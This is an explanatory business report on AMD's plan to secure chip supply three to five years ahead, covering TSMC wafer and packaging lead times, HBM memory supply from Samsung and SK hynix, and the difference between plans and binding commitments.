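# AMD's Move to Planning Chip Supply Three to Five Years Ahead

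## What Lisa Su said in Taipei and Seoul

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is an American company that designs computer processors and pays other companies to make them. It sells central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in personal computers and servers; graphics processing units (GPUs); and Instinct accelerators, which are processors built for AI computation. In the accelerator market, it is the closest rival of the much larger Nvidia. In *리사 수 AMD 회장 "한국은 AI 핵심 파트너"…투자·협력 확대* (2026), 권 reported for the Korean news site iNews24 that AMD's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $13.4 billion, 45% more than a year earlier. That included $8.5 billion from data centers, where sales had almost doubled.

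On 6 and 7 October 2026, AMD's chair and chief executive, Lisa Su, toured the company's suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea. She told reporters that AMD was planning three to five years ahead. How far ahead a company and its suppliers plan capacity matters more to AMD than to a manufacturer with its own plants, because AMD can sell only as many chips as its suppliers can make, and they need years to add capacity.

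### How AMD gets an accelerator made

To produce each accelerator, AMD needs a foundry, a memory maker and a packager. A foundry makes chips that other companies design. AMD's main foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), builds the circuits on silicon discs called wafers, and the industry measures foundry capacity in wafers. The memory maker supplies high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked so that they fit right beside the processor and feed it data quickly. AMD buys HBM from two Korean companies, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix. The packager joins the processor chips and memory stacks into one component, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC often does this step too, because the main method for AI chips, CoWoS, is its own. Electronics manufacturers such as Foxconn then build the finished components into servers.

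AMD can ship only as many accelerators as its scarcest part allows. If TSMC could supply and package chips for 100,000 accelerators but the memory makers could send HBM for only 80,000, AMD would ship 80,000 and couldn't use the spare wafers and packaging slots until more memory arrived. A plan that covers only wafers is therefore of little use, which helps explain why Su met foundry, memory and server companies on one trip.

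### Taipei, 6 October

Su spent the Tuesday with Taiwanese partners. The chairmen of Foxconn and the computer maker Asus came to her hotel, and she was due to meet TSMC in Hsinchu that afternoon, according to 鍾 (2026), in *來台鞏固供應鏈！蘇姿丰：產能上升 但未來需求更多*. Su told the press that AMD had raised its supply during 2026 and would "substantially increase" it in 2027, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *AMD plans to substantially increase chip supply in 2027, CEO says* (2026). She had come partly to make sure suppliers could keep up, with both CPUs and GPUs.

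Su's remark about the planning horizon came after a reporter asked whether TSMC had talked to AMD about a possible investment in Texas. TSMC has since applied for tax relief on a plant there of about $22.6 billion but has not yet decided to build it, according to DIGITIMES's *台積電德州設廠計畫曝光 投資規模估達226億美元* (2026). Su did not answer directly, but spoke of "very, very high demand for the next several years" and said "we need more advanced wafer capacity". Reuters paraphrased her as adding that AMD was now planning three to five years ahead.

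"Advanced" here means the newest manufacturing processes, which AMD's most profitable chips depend on. Su had been asked where TSMC might build, and she replied with how much AMD would need. She was due to meet TSMC within hours. Her answer seems partly intended to tell the company that AMD would have a use for new plants wherever they were built.

Other reports from Taipei emphasized different points. Focus Taiwan's *AMD to expand Taiwan supply chain investment as chip demand grows* (2026) led with Su's intention to invest more in Taiwanese suppliers while demand for computing chips exceeds supply. *記憶體太缺！「她」認證：須提早5年規劃產能* (2026), from 三立新聞網, the website of the Taiwanese broadcaster SET, focused on the memory shortage, under a headline to the effect that companies must plan capacity five years ahead.

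### Seoul, 7 October

Su had planned to spend two days in South Korea but cut the visit to one because of urgent business in Washington, according to the business daily Herald Economy (헤럴드경제) in *AMD 리사 수, 삼성·SK 반도체 수장 연쇄 회동…HBM 동맹 강화* (2026). She first met a deputy science minister and a group of Korean AI companies. She then met Kwak Noh-jung, the chief executive of SK hynix, and attended an AMD event for computer gamers. Her last stop was Samsung, where talks and dinner lasted three hours and sixteen minutes, according to 권 and 황 (2026), in *AMD 리사 수, 삼성서 3시간16분…전영현과 'AI 동맹' 확대 논의[종합]*.

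Su spoke to reporters after the gamers' event, between her meetings with the two memory makers. 권 (2026), in *리사 수 AMD CEO "한국 게이머는 세계 최고…삼성·SK와 3~5년 내다본다"*, gives the fullest account. Su said that Korea was very important to AMD for supply and partnerships, and that it was important to plan with partners for the next three to five years, "not simply one, two or three". She called semiconductors a "team sport", and AI the fastest-moving field she had seen in her career. AMD had begun shipping its new accelerator, the MI455X, and Helios, the rack-sized AI system built around it. Both use HBM4, the current generation of high-bandwidth memory, and Su said that Samsung and SK hynix were both supporting AMD well. She expected the HBM partnerships to last several product generations. On whether Samsung might also make chips for AMD as a foundry, she said only that AMD kept looking at opportunities.

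### Where the versions differ

Su apparently spoke English in Seoul, since 헤럴드경제 prints one of her replies, "too much information", in English. The Korean quotations are therefore translations, and some of the differences between them may come from the reporters.

| Report | Period | What the period applies to | Whose words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AsiaOne (Reuters), Taipei | Three to five years | AMD's own planning | Reporter's paraphrase |
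| 三立新聞網, Taipei | Five years | Planning of capacity | Headline |
| 권, Seoul | Three to five years, not simply one, two or three | Planning together with partners | Translated quotation |
| 권 and 황, Seoul | Three to five years, not one, two or three | Planning together, in one sentence with "team sport" | Translated quotation |
| 헤럴드경제, Seoul | Three to five years or more, not about one to three | Partnerships | Translated quotation |

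The three-to-five-year range is well supported because reporters in two countries heard it on consecutive days. The Taiwanese headline mentions only five years.

It is less certain what the three-to-five-year range applies to. In 헤럴드경제's version, Su is looking for partnerships that last three to five years or longer, and she names system components, wafers, packaging and memory as fields in which Korean companies could work with AMD. A partnership of that length requires more from a supplier than a shared plan does, because both sides have to stay in it, but it is not a contract. None of the quotations mentions volumes, prices, prepayments or a signed agreement. 권 writes that AMD has to secure quantities of HBM, CPUs and packaging years in advance, which would normally take a contract, but that sentence is not a quotation and seems to be the reporter's explanation.

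In Taipei, according to Reuters, Su described what AMD was doing, but in Seoul she said what it was important to do, which is closer to a request. She made it in front of the Korean press on the day she met both memory makers. The remark may still be true, but it wasn't a neutral description of AMD's procurement, because a buyer who wants suppliers to build more has good reason to talk about the long term.

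Su also did not say in any of these quotations how many years ahead AMD used to plan. The years she dismissed in Seoul stood for short-term thinking in general, and she did not say that AMD used to plan that way. The word "now" in the Reuters paraphrase is the only evidence in her remarks that AMD's practice has changed.

### How new the practice is

Some of it predates October. In March 2026 Su took questions from Joseph Moore, a semiconductor analyst at the bank Morgan Stanley. According to MarketBeat's *Advanced Micro Devices CEO Lisa Su Teases MI450 Ramp*, she said that AMD plans years ahead with its vendors for the memory that its MI450 accelerators, the generation that includes the MI455X, need. MarketBeat produced the summary with software, and it paraphrases her, so it is less reliable than a transcript. The claim is still plausible, because a processor and its HBM have to fit each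 other, and the companies settle much of that long before production. 권 and 황 recall that AMD and SK hynix developed the first HBM together and that AMD put it into a graphics card in 2015.

MarketBeat's summary could describe an agreement on either which memory will go with which processor or how many stacks AMD will buy in a given year. It gives no number of years.

Su's March statements about other parts of the supply chain covered shorter periods. She said AMD "definitely" had enough CoWoS capacity to ship in volume in the second half of 2026, which was a few months away. CPUs were in short supply because the market had grown faster than AMD expected, and the company was working with its suppliers to expand capacity through 2026 and 2027. That horizon of under two years is the closest support in her March remarks for the idea that AMD used to look only a year or two ahead. But she was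 describing when extra capacity would arrive, and AMD may well have had plans that extended further.

AMD had also used the phrase "three to five years" before. In the same conversation, Su repeated a financial target that AMD had given investors some months earlier, growth of roughly 35% a year over the next three to five years. At that rate, revenue would be about two and a half times as large after three years and four and a half times as large after five. Having told investors to expect this growth, AMD would eventually have to ask its suppliers whether they could support it.

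It seems most likely that AMD already planned its memory supply several years ahead and has now extended its wafer and packaging planning to match, partly because of the CPU shortage. In October, Su put the planning horizon at three to five years and extended it to the whole supply chain. Her public remarks don't show how large a change this was inside AMD.

### Plans, forecasts and commitments

Much of what people may infer from the remark depends on distinguishing forecasts, plans and commitments, which business news tends to conflate. A forecast is an estimate of what customers will want, such as Su's statement that demand will be very high for several years. A plan is what a company intends to do about its forecast. Here that means working out with TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix how many wafers, packages and memory stacks AMD would need in, say, 2029, and what the suppliers would have to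 build by then. Each side can revise a plan when the forecast changes without owing the other money. A commitment is a legally binding obligation. For AMD it is usually a purchase commitment, which the company has to disclose in its accounts. If demand falls, AMD must still take the goods, pay for them anyway or negotiate its way out.

A hypothetical example shows how much a forecast, a plan agreed with suppliers and a signed contract can differ. AMD expects to sell a million accelerators in 2030. It agrees with its suppliers on what making a million would require, but signs contracts for only enough parts to make 300,000. Customers then want only 200,000. The forecast was too high by 800,000, but AMD is liable for excess parts for only 100,000. The suppliers may be worse off if they built capacity for a million because of the plan.

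By these definitions, Su announced no commitment on either day. The increase in supply for 2027 is a plan, though probably one backed by firm orders, since the year was less than three months away. Planning supply three to five years ahead is more clearly just a plan. MarketWatch's *AMD's chief executive is planning to invest 'tens of billions'* (2026) put a different kind of statement, an investment pledge, in its headline, but an intention to invest any sum doesn't oblige AMD to buy anything. The memorandum of understanding that AMD signed with Samsung in March is harder to classify. It made Samsung a preferred supplier of HBM4 for the MI455X, but such memoranda generally record what two companies intend to do and leave the binding terms to later contracts.

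The remark therefore raises the question of how much of AMD's plan for the next three to five years is covered by contracts that bind AMD to buy and its suppliers to deliver. Part of the answer is in AMD's accounts and its suppliers' disclosures.

Planning this far ahead also raises a question about demand, where the evidence is weaker. Su told reporters in Seoul that nothing in her career had moved as fast as AI, and a fast-moving field is hard to forecast five years out. Only weeks earlier, investors had been uneasy about how long the boom would last. MarketWatch noted that the main American index of semiconductor shares lost about a third of its value in August amid those doubts, and began to recover only in the second half of September.

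## How long it takes to add wafer and packaging capacity

The three to five years that Su spoke of match the time TSMC needs to bring a new fab, a factory that makes chips on wafers, to full production. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) in April, C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told analysts that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to raise production from the first wafers to the full rate. A fab that TSMC decided on in October 2026, when Su spoke, would reach full production between October 2029 and October 2031.

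Wei had a motive to stress how slow the business is, because analysts were asking him about competitors, including the Terafab chip complex that Elon Musk plans in Texas. He repeatedly answered that there were "no shortcuts". But he also used the same figure to explain why TSMC could not supply enough chips, which did not flatter the company. TSMC's projects in Arizona and Japan also roughly follow the schedule he described.

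### The steps in a new wafer plant

TSMC's Arizona site shows most of the steps at once because its fabs are at different stages. According to the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), in January 2026 one fab was in volume production, a second was built but did not yet have its machines, and a third was under construction. TSMC was applying for permits for a fourth fab and for its first packaging plant in the state, and it had just bought more land nearby.

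Wei did not say how much of the two to three years is for permits and how much is for construction. He did say that TSMC still had to obtain permits in the United States despite the government's help, so a company starting on a new site should probably allow extra time for them.

Construction includes the clean room, a hall where the air is heavily filtered because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. TSMC can start building before it knows exactly what it will make there. Its second fab in Japan was under construction in January, when the company had not yet settled on a process (a generation of manufacturing technology). By April it had chosen a 3-nanometer process, with volume production due in 2028. Smaller numbers mean newer processes, and TSMC's newest in volume production is 2-nanometer.

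Machines take longer to arrange than buildings. The most important are lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on the wafer with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and its capacity is limited. An analyst asking a question in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) said in July 2026 that ASML had just announced it would expand EUV capacity for 2028, so a chipmaker that wants more machines than ASML had previously planned to build may wait a year and a half or more. Earlier in the call, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, had said that the company works with toolmakers well in advance and foresaw no bottleneck. By October he described equipment supply as tight, according to 张's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of TSMC's third-quarter results call on the financial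 news site Wallstreetcn.

Engineers then install the machines and qualify the line by running test wafers until the results are good and consistent enough for customers' products. The building for TSMC's second Arizona fab was complete by January 2026, engineers were still moving in and installing tools in October, and TSMC expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027. That would be at least 18 months from a finished building to volume production, even after TSMC brought the schedule forward.

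Production then ramps up at a rate that depends on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If a wafer has room for 60 large processors, a 40% yield gives the foundry 24 working chips, and an 80% yield gives it 48 from the same machines. In July TSMC reported a yield close to 90% for a test memory chip on A14, the process after 2-nanometer, although volume production was not due until 2028. AI processors will start with lower yields because they are much larger than that test chip, and a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect.

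TSMC's 2-nanometer process shows how gradually output grows after production starts. The company began volume production in the last quarter of 2025. Three quarters later, 2-nanometer chips brought in 8% of its wafer revenue, and it expects its annual capacity for the 2-nanometer family to more than double in 2027.

A wafer goes through hundreds of operations, layer after layer. Four months is a reasonable estimate for a leading-edge processor, even in a fab running at full rate. A customer that wants more chips next month is therefore too late to order them, even if the foundry has idle machines.

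In July, Wei gave a longer figure of five to seven years for A14, which includes developing the process as well as construction and the ramp. AMD does not need to plan for all of that time, since TSMC develops a process for many customers and starts long before any of them orders wafers.

### What TSMC can do sooner

TSMC can increase output somewhat without building new fabs. It is converting 5-nanometer machines in Taiwan to 3-nanometer work, shifting production between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer lines, and getting more wafers out of existing equipment. Wei said in January that these productivity gains would be the main source of extra supply in 2026 and 2027. TSMC's 2026 spending on new plants would add almost nothing that year and a little in 2027. He intended it to increase supply in 2028 and 2029.

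TSMC can also build faster than its own rule on a site it already runs. In October 2026 it announced another 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028, at most 20 months later. TSMC had probably started preparing the site before the announcement, and it knows the 3-nanometer process well. The three-to-five-year figure fits a new plant on a new site better than an addition to an existing one.

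### Why packaging is quicker, and what holds it back

CoWoS places processors and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of wiring that connects them. The packager then mounts the assembly on a substrate, a small, very dense circuit board that links it to the rest of the server. The wiring on an interposer is far coarser than the transistors in a processor, so a packaging line doesn't need ASML's EUV machines.

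Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives a lead time of eight months. If installation and qualification take about six months, a packager with an empty hall could have a new line working in little more than a year.

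Packaging capacity also costs less to add than wafer capacity. TSMC has assigned 70% to 80% of its 2026 capital budget to advanced processes. Packaging, testing, mask making and other items together get 10% to 20%, and specialty technologies get the rest. More companies can also do packaging. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC's outside packaging partners were expanding in July. Wei said he welcomed EMIB, a rival packaging technology from Intel, because TSMC can sell more wafers if someone else packages them.

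*TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), from the newsletter AsiaAI.FYI, summarizes a Taiwanese report that projects CoWoS capacity will double from about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028. Chen reports market talk of at least 200,000 a month in 2027. The two figures are roughly consistent, but neither comes from TSMC.

Accelerator output may grow much more slowly than one would expect from those numbers, because packages are getting bigger. Chip engineers measure package size in reticles. A reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. In October Wei said that TSMC was mass-producing five-reticle packages and developing nine- and fourteen-reticle ones. A wafer holds only a little over half as many nine-reticle packages as five-reticle ones. If every customer moved from five to nine, doubling wafer output would produce only about 11% more packages,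 although each would contain more silicon.

*台积电确认AI趋势没变，先进封装产能什么时候能跟上？* (数码前卫派, 2026) lists substrates, bonding and testing as limits besides equipment. Packagers have to tune all of these together with the newest chips before yields rise. The column is self-published and not always careful with names, but its explanation is sound. Indecision about orders also causes delays. Chen reported in July that equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to divide up its orders. With a nine-month lead time, a machine ordered that month would arrive in April 2027.

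If the packager has no empty hall, it has to build one. AMD said in May 2026 that it would invest more than $10 billion in Taiwan's AI industry, mainly in packaging, substrates and manufacturing rack-sized systems. Su said the lead time on some of these investments was "quite long", so partners had to secure land, buildings and manufacturing capacity, according to Reuters' *Lisa Su Doubles Down on Taiwan Capacity as Global CPU Market Tightens* (2026). AMD was investing alongside them to have enough capacity through 2029. It was therefore already looking about three years ahead for this part of the supply chain five months before the October trip.

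The partners AMD named include the packagers ASE, SPIL and PTI, and the substrate makers Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus. Substrate makers build up their boards layer by layer in separate factories, so a packager can't make up a substrate shortage by buying more packaging machines. Su did not say how long either kind of plant takes to build. Both need land and a building, so two years seems a safer guess than eight months.

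### Working back from the end of 2029

To ship an accelerator on 31 December 2029, AMD would have to start packaging at the beginning of November, assuming that packaging, testing and assembly into a server take two months. TSMC would have to start the wafers at the beginning of July, assuming four months in the fab. The earlier dates in the table are counted back from these two.

| Decision | Time needed | Last date |
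|---|---|---|
| TSMC commits to a new fab that must be at full output | Three to five years (TSMC) | July 2024 to July 2026 |
| TSMC commits to a new fab that only has to produce its first wafers | Two to three years (TSMC) | July 2026 to July 2027 |
| AMD starts working with TSMC on the chip and its capacity | At least two to three years (TSMC) | July 2026 to July 2027 |
| A supplier commits to a new packaging or substrate plant | About two years (assumed) | November 2027 |
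| TSMC starts installing machines in a finished fab building | About 18 months (as in Arizona) | January 2028 |
| A packager orders equipment for an existing hall | Seven to nine months for delivery (Chen), plus six to install and qualify (assumed) | August to October 2028 |
| TSMC starts the wafers | Four months in the fab, then two for packaging and assembly (assumed) | July 2029 |

The ranges are wide and some of the durations are assumptions, so a date could easily shift by several months. The order of the decisions is more reliable than the dates.

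A company that plans two years ahead would start planning for this accelerator at the end of 2027. It could still get packaging equipment installed in an existing hall. TSMC could also still fit out a finished fab, but only if it had already ordered the machines. If lithography machines take a year to arrive, TSMC would have to order them around January 2027. It would be too late to build a new fab, and slightly too late to build a new packaging or substrate plant. It would also be late to begin work on the chip itself. Wei said in January that TSMC now engages with customers at least two to three years in advance because the processes have become so complex.

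With three years' notice, AMD could ask for new packaging plants and perhaps the first wafers from a new fab, but not a new fab at full output. Full output requires close to five years' notice, and more on the slowest schedule. Su's range of three to five years is therefore about the time needed to add wafer capacity, and longer than packaging alone would need.

By October 2026 it was already too late for a new fab to reach full output in time for this accelerator. Most of AMD's 2029 wafers will have to come from plants that TSMC has built or is building, so for that year AMD is negotiating mainly over its share of their output. AMD's talks about later years could still influence how much TSMC builds, but TSMC also makes its own estimate of demand. Wei said in July that he believed what each customer told him, but that the numbers taken together were "not a truth".

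### Where supply stood in late 2026

TSMC began 2026 with a capital budget of $52 billion to $56 billion, after spending $40.9 billion in 2025. In July it raised the range to $60 billion to $64 billion. In October it raised its forecast for the year's sales growth to 44% but left the budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). TSMC would have struggled to spend more with eleven weeks of the year left and equipment scarce, so the unchanged budget doesn't necessarily mean it had doubts.

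TSMC may struggle to spend even what it has budgeted. It spent $13.84 billion in the third quarter and $40.64 billion in the first nine months, according to 张 in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. To reach the bottom of its budgeted range, it would have to spend about $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, 40% more than in the third.

TSMC is using the money to work on about 20 new fabs at once, up from its usual four or five. In October, Wei listed 13 plants for advanced processes and packaging in Taiwan over the next several years, and five or six abroad. In July, the company had added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei would not give a timetable for that expansion because the pace would depend on the market and customers' needs, so TSMC can still slow down those later fabs.

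TSMC said in October that it was too early to give a budget for 2027. According to 张, Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion, UBS $90 billion, and the average forecast in a Bloomberg survey is $75 billion. If spending takes two to three years to produce wafers, as Wei said in January, the 2027 budget is about the last one that can do much to increase the supply of accelerators shipped at the end of 2029.

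TSMC's 3-nanometer, 2-nanometer and CoWoS capacity was all still short of demand late in the third quarter, with Nvidia and Apple taking the largest shares, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). Wei said in July that tight packaging supply was limiting his customers' growth. 数码前卫派 reports that customers have booked CoWoS into 2027 and that packaging has become scarcer than wafers. Packagers can add lines faster than foundries can add fabs, but demand for packaging has evidently grown even faster.

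The shortage had not ended by late November. On the 23rd, Taiwan's premier met representatives of finance and industry to shore up confidence after a spell of bad news about AI. Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive who also chairs the Taiwan Semiconductor Industry Association, told the meeting that the industry was still strong and that short-term swings had not changed its growth. DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026) reports in its headline that demand for advanced processes still exceeded capacity. Because the meeting was meant to reassure, Hou's remarks are weaker evidence than TSMC's October accounts, though they agree with what the company had been telling investors.

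### Texas

On 15 October Wei confirmed that TSMC had begun to look beyond Arizona for sites in the United States, including Texas, where it had sent a team. The reporter in Taipei had asked Su about this nine days earlier. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reported that TSMC was also discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab. Wei said several forms of cooperation were possible but TSMC would have to operate the plant.

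The possible scale has since become clearer. *TSMC eyes a multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips* (Stan, 2026) put the cost at no less than $20 billion for each fab. In November, *TSMC's next US chip plant could land in Sherman* (Wang, 2026) described development documents in which an unnamed manufacturer proposes to invest $45 billion in two fabs in Sherman, a city north of Dallas. That averages $22.5 billion per fab, close to the $22.6 billion plant for which TSMC has sought tax relief, so the two proposals may well be parts of one project.

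A Texas fab would come too late to do much for AMD before 2030. If TSMC committed to one in January 2027, the fab would produce its first wafers between early 2029 and early 2030 and reach full output between 2030 and 2032, or later if permits were delayed. Taking over a building at Terafab might save some construction time, but TSMC would still have to install its machines and ramp up production. The wafers would also need packaging, and TSMC's first American packaging plant was only at the permit stage in January 2026. A Texas fab would therefore mostly affect the last years of a five-year plan for AMD. Su said in Taipei that AMD needed more advanced wafer capacity, which makes most sense as a comment on those years.

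### Samsung as another foundry

AMD could also buy wafers from Samsung, which runs a foundry business alongside its memory business. A memorandum the two companies signed in March 2026 committed them to look for foundry opportunities. Samsung hopes to turn its memory relationship with AMD into foundry orders, according to a Korean report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AMD seeks 'broader partnership' with Samsung*. Samsung has some leverage because HBM is scarce.

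There was no sign of a deal in October. 권 and 황 reported that when journalists asked Su about the foundry after her long meeting at Samsung, she spoke of a broad partnership but gave no details of any contract. They also understood that Han Jin-man, who heads the foundry business, was not at the dinner.

The most specific forecast comes from Son In-jun, an analyst at the Korean brokerage Eugene Investment & Securities. At a seminar the day before Su arrived in Seoul, he argued that TSMC was struggling to take on all the orders for advanced chips. He lists AMD as a likely customer for Samsung's 2-nanometer process, starting in the first half of 2028 with gaming GPUs and CPUs for notebooks and servers. Neither AMD nor Samsung has confirmed this.

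The date is ambitious because a chip design does not carry over from one foundry to another. Each foundry has its own rules for how small and how close together the parts of a circuit can be, and transistors from different foundries differ in speed and power use. Designers have to replace or adapt the ready-made blocks for logic, memory and connections that make up most of a processor. They then send the foundry a test design, measure the resulting chip, correct the design and try again. Once the final version works, the foundry still has to prepare capacity and raise the yield.

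Wei said in January that a customer needs two or three years to make full use of an advanced process, and that the approved product then takes another one to two years to ramp up. In July he put the total at about five years and said that changing foundries was not easy. He was defending TSMC's market share both times, and an experienced customer with a simpler chip might be quicker. But TSMC's customers do start early, and by July 2026 they were already submitting chip designs for A14, two years before volume production.

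By Wei's figures, AMD's engineers would have had to start between early 2025 and early 2026 for a chip to enter production at Samsung in the first half of 2028. Son's forecast is therefore believable only if AMD has been working with Samsung's process for some time or can move unusually fast. If AMD started at the end of 2026, the first chips would come in 2029 at the earliest, with large volumes a year or two later.

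Son's list also contains no Instinct accelerators, but Samsung could still indirectly help AMD make more of them. AMD makes its new Venice server CPUs on TSMC's 2-nanometer process. If it moved some later CPUs to Samsung, it might be able to use the freed TSMC wafers for accelerators. TSMC would have to agree, and the extra accelerators would still need packaging and HBM.

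## Memory supply and multi-year contracts

HBM limits AMD's accelerator output as much as wafers and packaging do. Each MI455X, AMD's newest accelerator, has 432 gigabytes of HBM4, according to Wccftech. AMD says the memory is in 12 stacks, which works out to 36 gigabytes per stack. AMD would need 1.2 million stacks, or 43.2 million gigabytes, to build 100,000 of these accelerators.

AMD advertises its large memory as an advantage because big AI models have to fit into it. According to slides from July 2026 (AMD, 2026), a Helios rack has 31 terabytes of HBM across 72 accelerators, 50% more than Nvidia's competing Vera Rubin rack. During a shortage this is a disadvantage, because Nvidia could fill three racks with the HBM that AMD needs for two.

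Kovar (2026) reports in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that AMD's customers plan to install roughly 3 gigawatts of its systems in 2027. If each accelerator draws 3 to 4 kilowatts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, 3 gigawatts would power 750,000 to a million accelerators. At 12 memory stacks each, they would need 9 to 12 million stacks.

### How memory makers build a stack

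HBM is made by stacking chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The memory maker etches thousands of holes through each chip and fills them with copper so that signals can travel vertically through the stack. It then grinds the wafers thinner than a human hair and bonds the chips on top of one another. A base die at the bottom passes data between the stack and the accelerator. Samsung makes its HBM4 base die on a 4-nanometer logic process, so producing its HBM4 requires some foundry capacity as well as memory capacity.

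A 36-gigabyte stack usually has twelve 3-gigabyte memory chips, and one bad bond can ruin the whole stack. If 99% of the bonds succeed, 89% of twelve-layer stacks will work, but if 98% succeed, only 78% will.

HBM takes more wafer area per gigabyte than ordinary memory, partly because of these losses and partly because the copper connections and very wide data link take up room on every chip. Micron, an American company and the third large HBM maker, told investors in 2024 that HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, needed about three times as many wafers as ordinary DDR5 memory for the same number of bits. It expected a higher ratio for HBM4.

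AMD's 100,000 accelerators would contain 14.4 million memory chips. Under the rough assumptions that a wafer holds 500 chips and 60% of them end up in working stacks, the memory makers would have to process 48,000 wafers.

Later generations of HBM will probably need more fab capacity per gigabyte. On its 29 October 2026 results call, Samsung said the next two generations, HBM4E and HBM5, would have larger chips and more metal wiring steps, which would hold back supply, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. AMD therefore can't assume a fab will produce as many gigabytes of HBM in 2030 as in 2027.

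Memory makers could use much of their HBM capacity to make PC and phone memory instead, so producing HBM also makes those products more expensive. Kovar reports that Su blamed higher memory and component costs for slowing PC sales, and that AMD is planning for the PC market to shrink by at least 10% in 2027. When AMD buys more HBM for its accelerators, it adds slightly to the memory shortage that is hurting sales of its PC processors.

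Turning a blank wafer into a tested HBM stack takes about six months, including three or four in the fab. For the accelerator that AMD ships on 31 December 2029, the memory maker would have to start its wafers in early May, two months before TSMC starts the wafers for the processor.

### Why AMD can't simply switch suppliers

AMD has to qualify each supplier's HBM with its accelerator before using it, so it can't just buy from whichever supplier has some left over. The memory and processor sit in one package, where the processor heats the memory and the two exchange signals over thousands of very short wires. The memory maker sends samples, and AMD has them built into test packages, runs them hot for long periods and counts the errors. If there are too many, the supplier changes its design or process and sends new samples, which can take months. AMD has to test again for each new generation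 of memory or processor.

HBM that qualifies for one accelerator does not automatically qualify for another. In May 2024 Reuters reported that Samsung's HBM had failed Nvidia's tests because of heat and power consumption, which Samsung disputed. Korean media did not report Nvidia's approval of Samsung's twelve-layer HBM3E until September 2025. By then AMD was already selling accelerators with HBM3E from Samsung, its main supplier for that generation.

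AMD may have made it easier for memory to qualify for the MI455X by using many stacks at moderate speed. Each stack has to deliver about 2 terabytes per second, based on the bandwidth in AMD's July slides, while Samsung gives a maximum of 3.3 for its HBM4. A supplier could probably sell AMD some stacks that are too slow for a more demanding customer.

Qualification also limits how precise a five-year plan can be. Samsung intends to start mass production of HBM4E in the first half of 2027, and HBM5 will come later. Nobody can test an HBM5 stack with an accelerator that AMD has not finished designing. AMD can agree with a supplier on how much capacity to reserve for 2030, but probably not on the exact product.

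### New plants and past price collapses

On a Samsung call in July 2026, Kim Jae-june, the company's head of memory sales, said that a new fab takes more than three years to start production (董, 2026, *三星电话会*). 董's transcript is an AI-assisted Chinese translation that misplaces some decimal points in the financial results, so it is more reliable for the contract terms than for those results.

If AMD wanted memory from a fab that Samsung had not yet decided to build, it would wait more than three years for the first wafers, about six months for the stacks and another two months for packaging and assembly, or at least three years and eight months in total. For accelerators shipping at the end of 2029, Samsung would have had to approve the fab by the end of April 2026. Memory alone would therefore be enough reason for AMD to plan about four years ahead.

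Several new plants were already on the way. The dates below are those the companies had given by January 2026, and some may have changed since.

| Company | Plant | Planned date |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | M15X, Cheongju | First HBM wafers in early 2026 |
| SK hynix | First fab in Yongin | First clean room opens in February 2027 |
| Samsung | P5, Pyeongtaek | In operation in 2028 |
| Micron | First new fab in Idaho | First wafers in mid-2027 |
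| Micron | Second new fab in Idaho | In operation by the end of 2028 |
| Micron | First fab in New York | Supply from 2030 |

Kim nevertheless expected no large increase in supply across the industry before 2028, and thought 2027 would be tighter than 2026. This is consistent with the table because a fab that opens in 2027 still has to install most of its machines and raise its yield.

Memory makers have good reason to be careful about building new fabs. Ordinary memory chips from different companies are largely interchangeable, so buyers choose mainly on price. A half-empty fab costs almost as much to run as a full one, so makers keep producing when demand drops, and prices can fall below cost. Plants ordered during the boom then open and make the glut worse. The German memory maker Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009, and Japan's Elpida did in 2012. Samsung's chip division lost almost 15 trillion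 won in 2023 but made 106.5 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026.

If Samsung built a fab because of AMD's forecast and AMD then bought less, Samsung would bear most of the loss. It could switch the fab back to ordinary memory, but other customers might well be cutting their orders at the same time. The equipment for stacking HBM would be harder to reuse. Kim said Samsung wanted more of its business to come from long-term orders because of the industry's repeated booms and slumps.

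### The memorandum of March 2026

Su and Jun Young-hyun, the head of Samsung's chip business, signed their memorandum of understanding on 18 March 2026 at Samsung's Pyeongtaek plant. According to the joint press release published by AMD (2026), the memorandum has three main points.

The first concerns HBM. The companies "will align on primary HBM4 supply" for the MI455X. "Primary" suggests that Samsung would supply the largest share, but not all of it. "Align on" leaves open whether they had already agreed on a quantity. Korean newspapers described the result more firmly. *AMD 리사 수, 삼성전자-SK하이닉스 반도체 수장 만나..AI 협력 행보 강화* (윤 and 임, 2026) reports that AMD named Samsung its priority supplier immediately after the signing.

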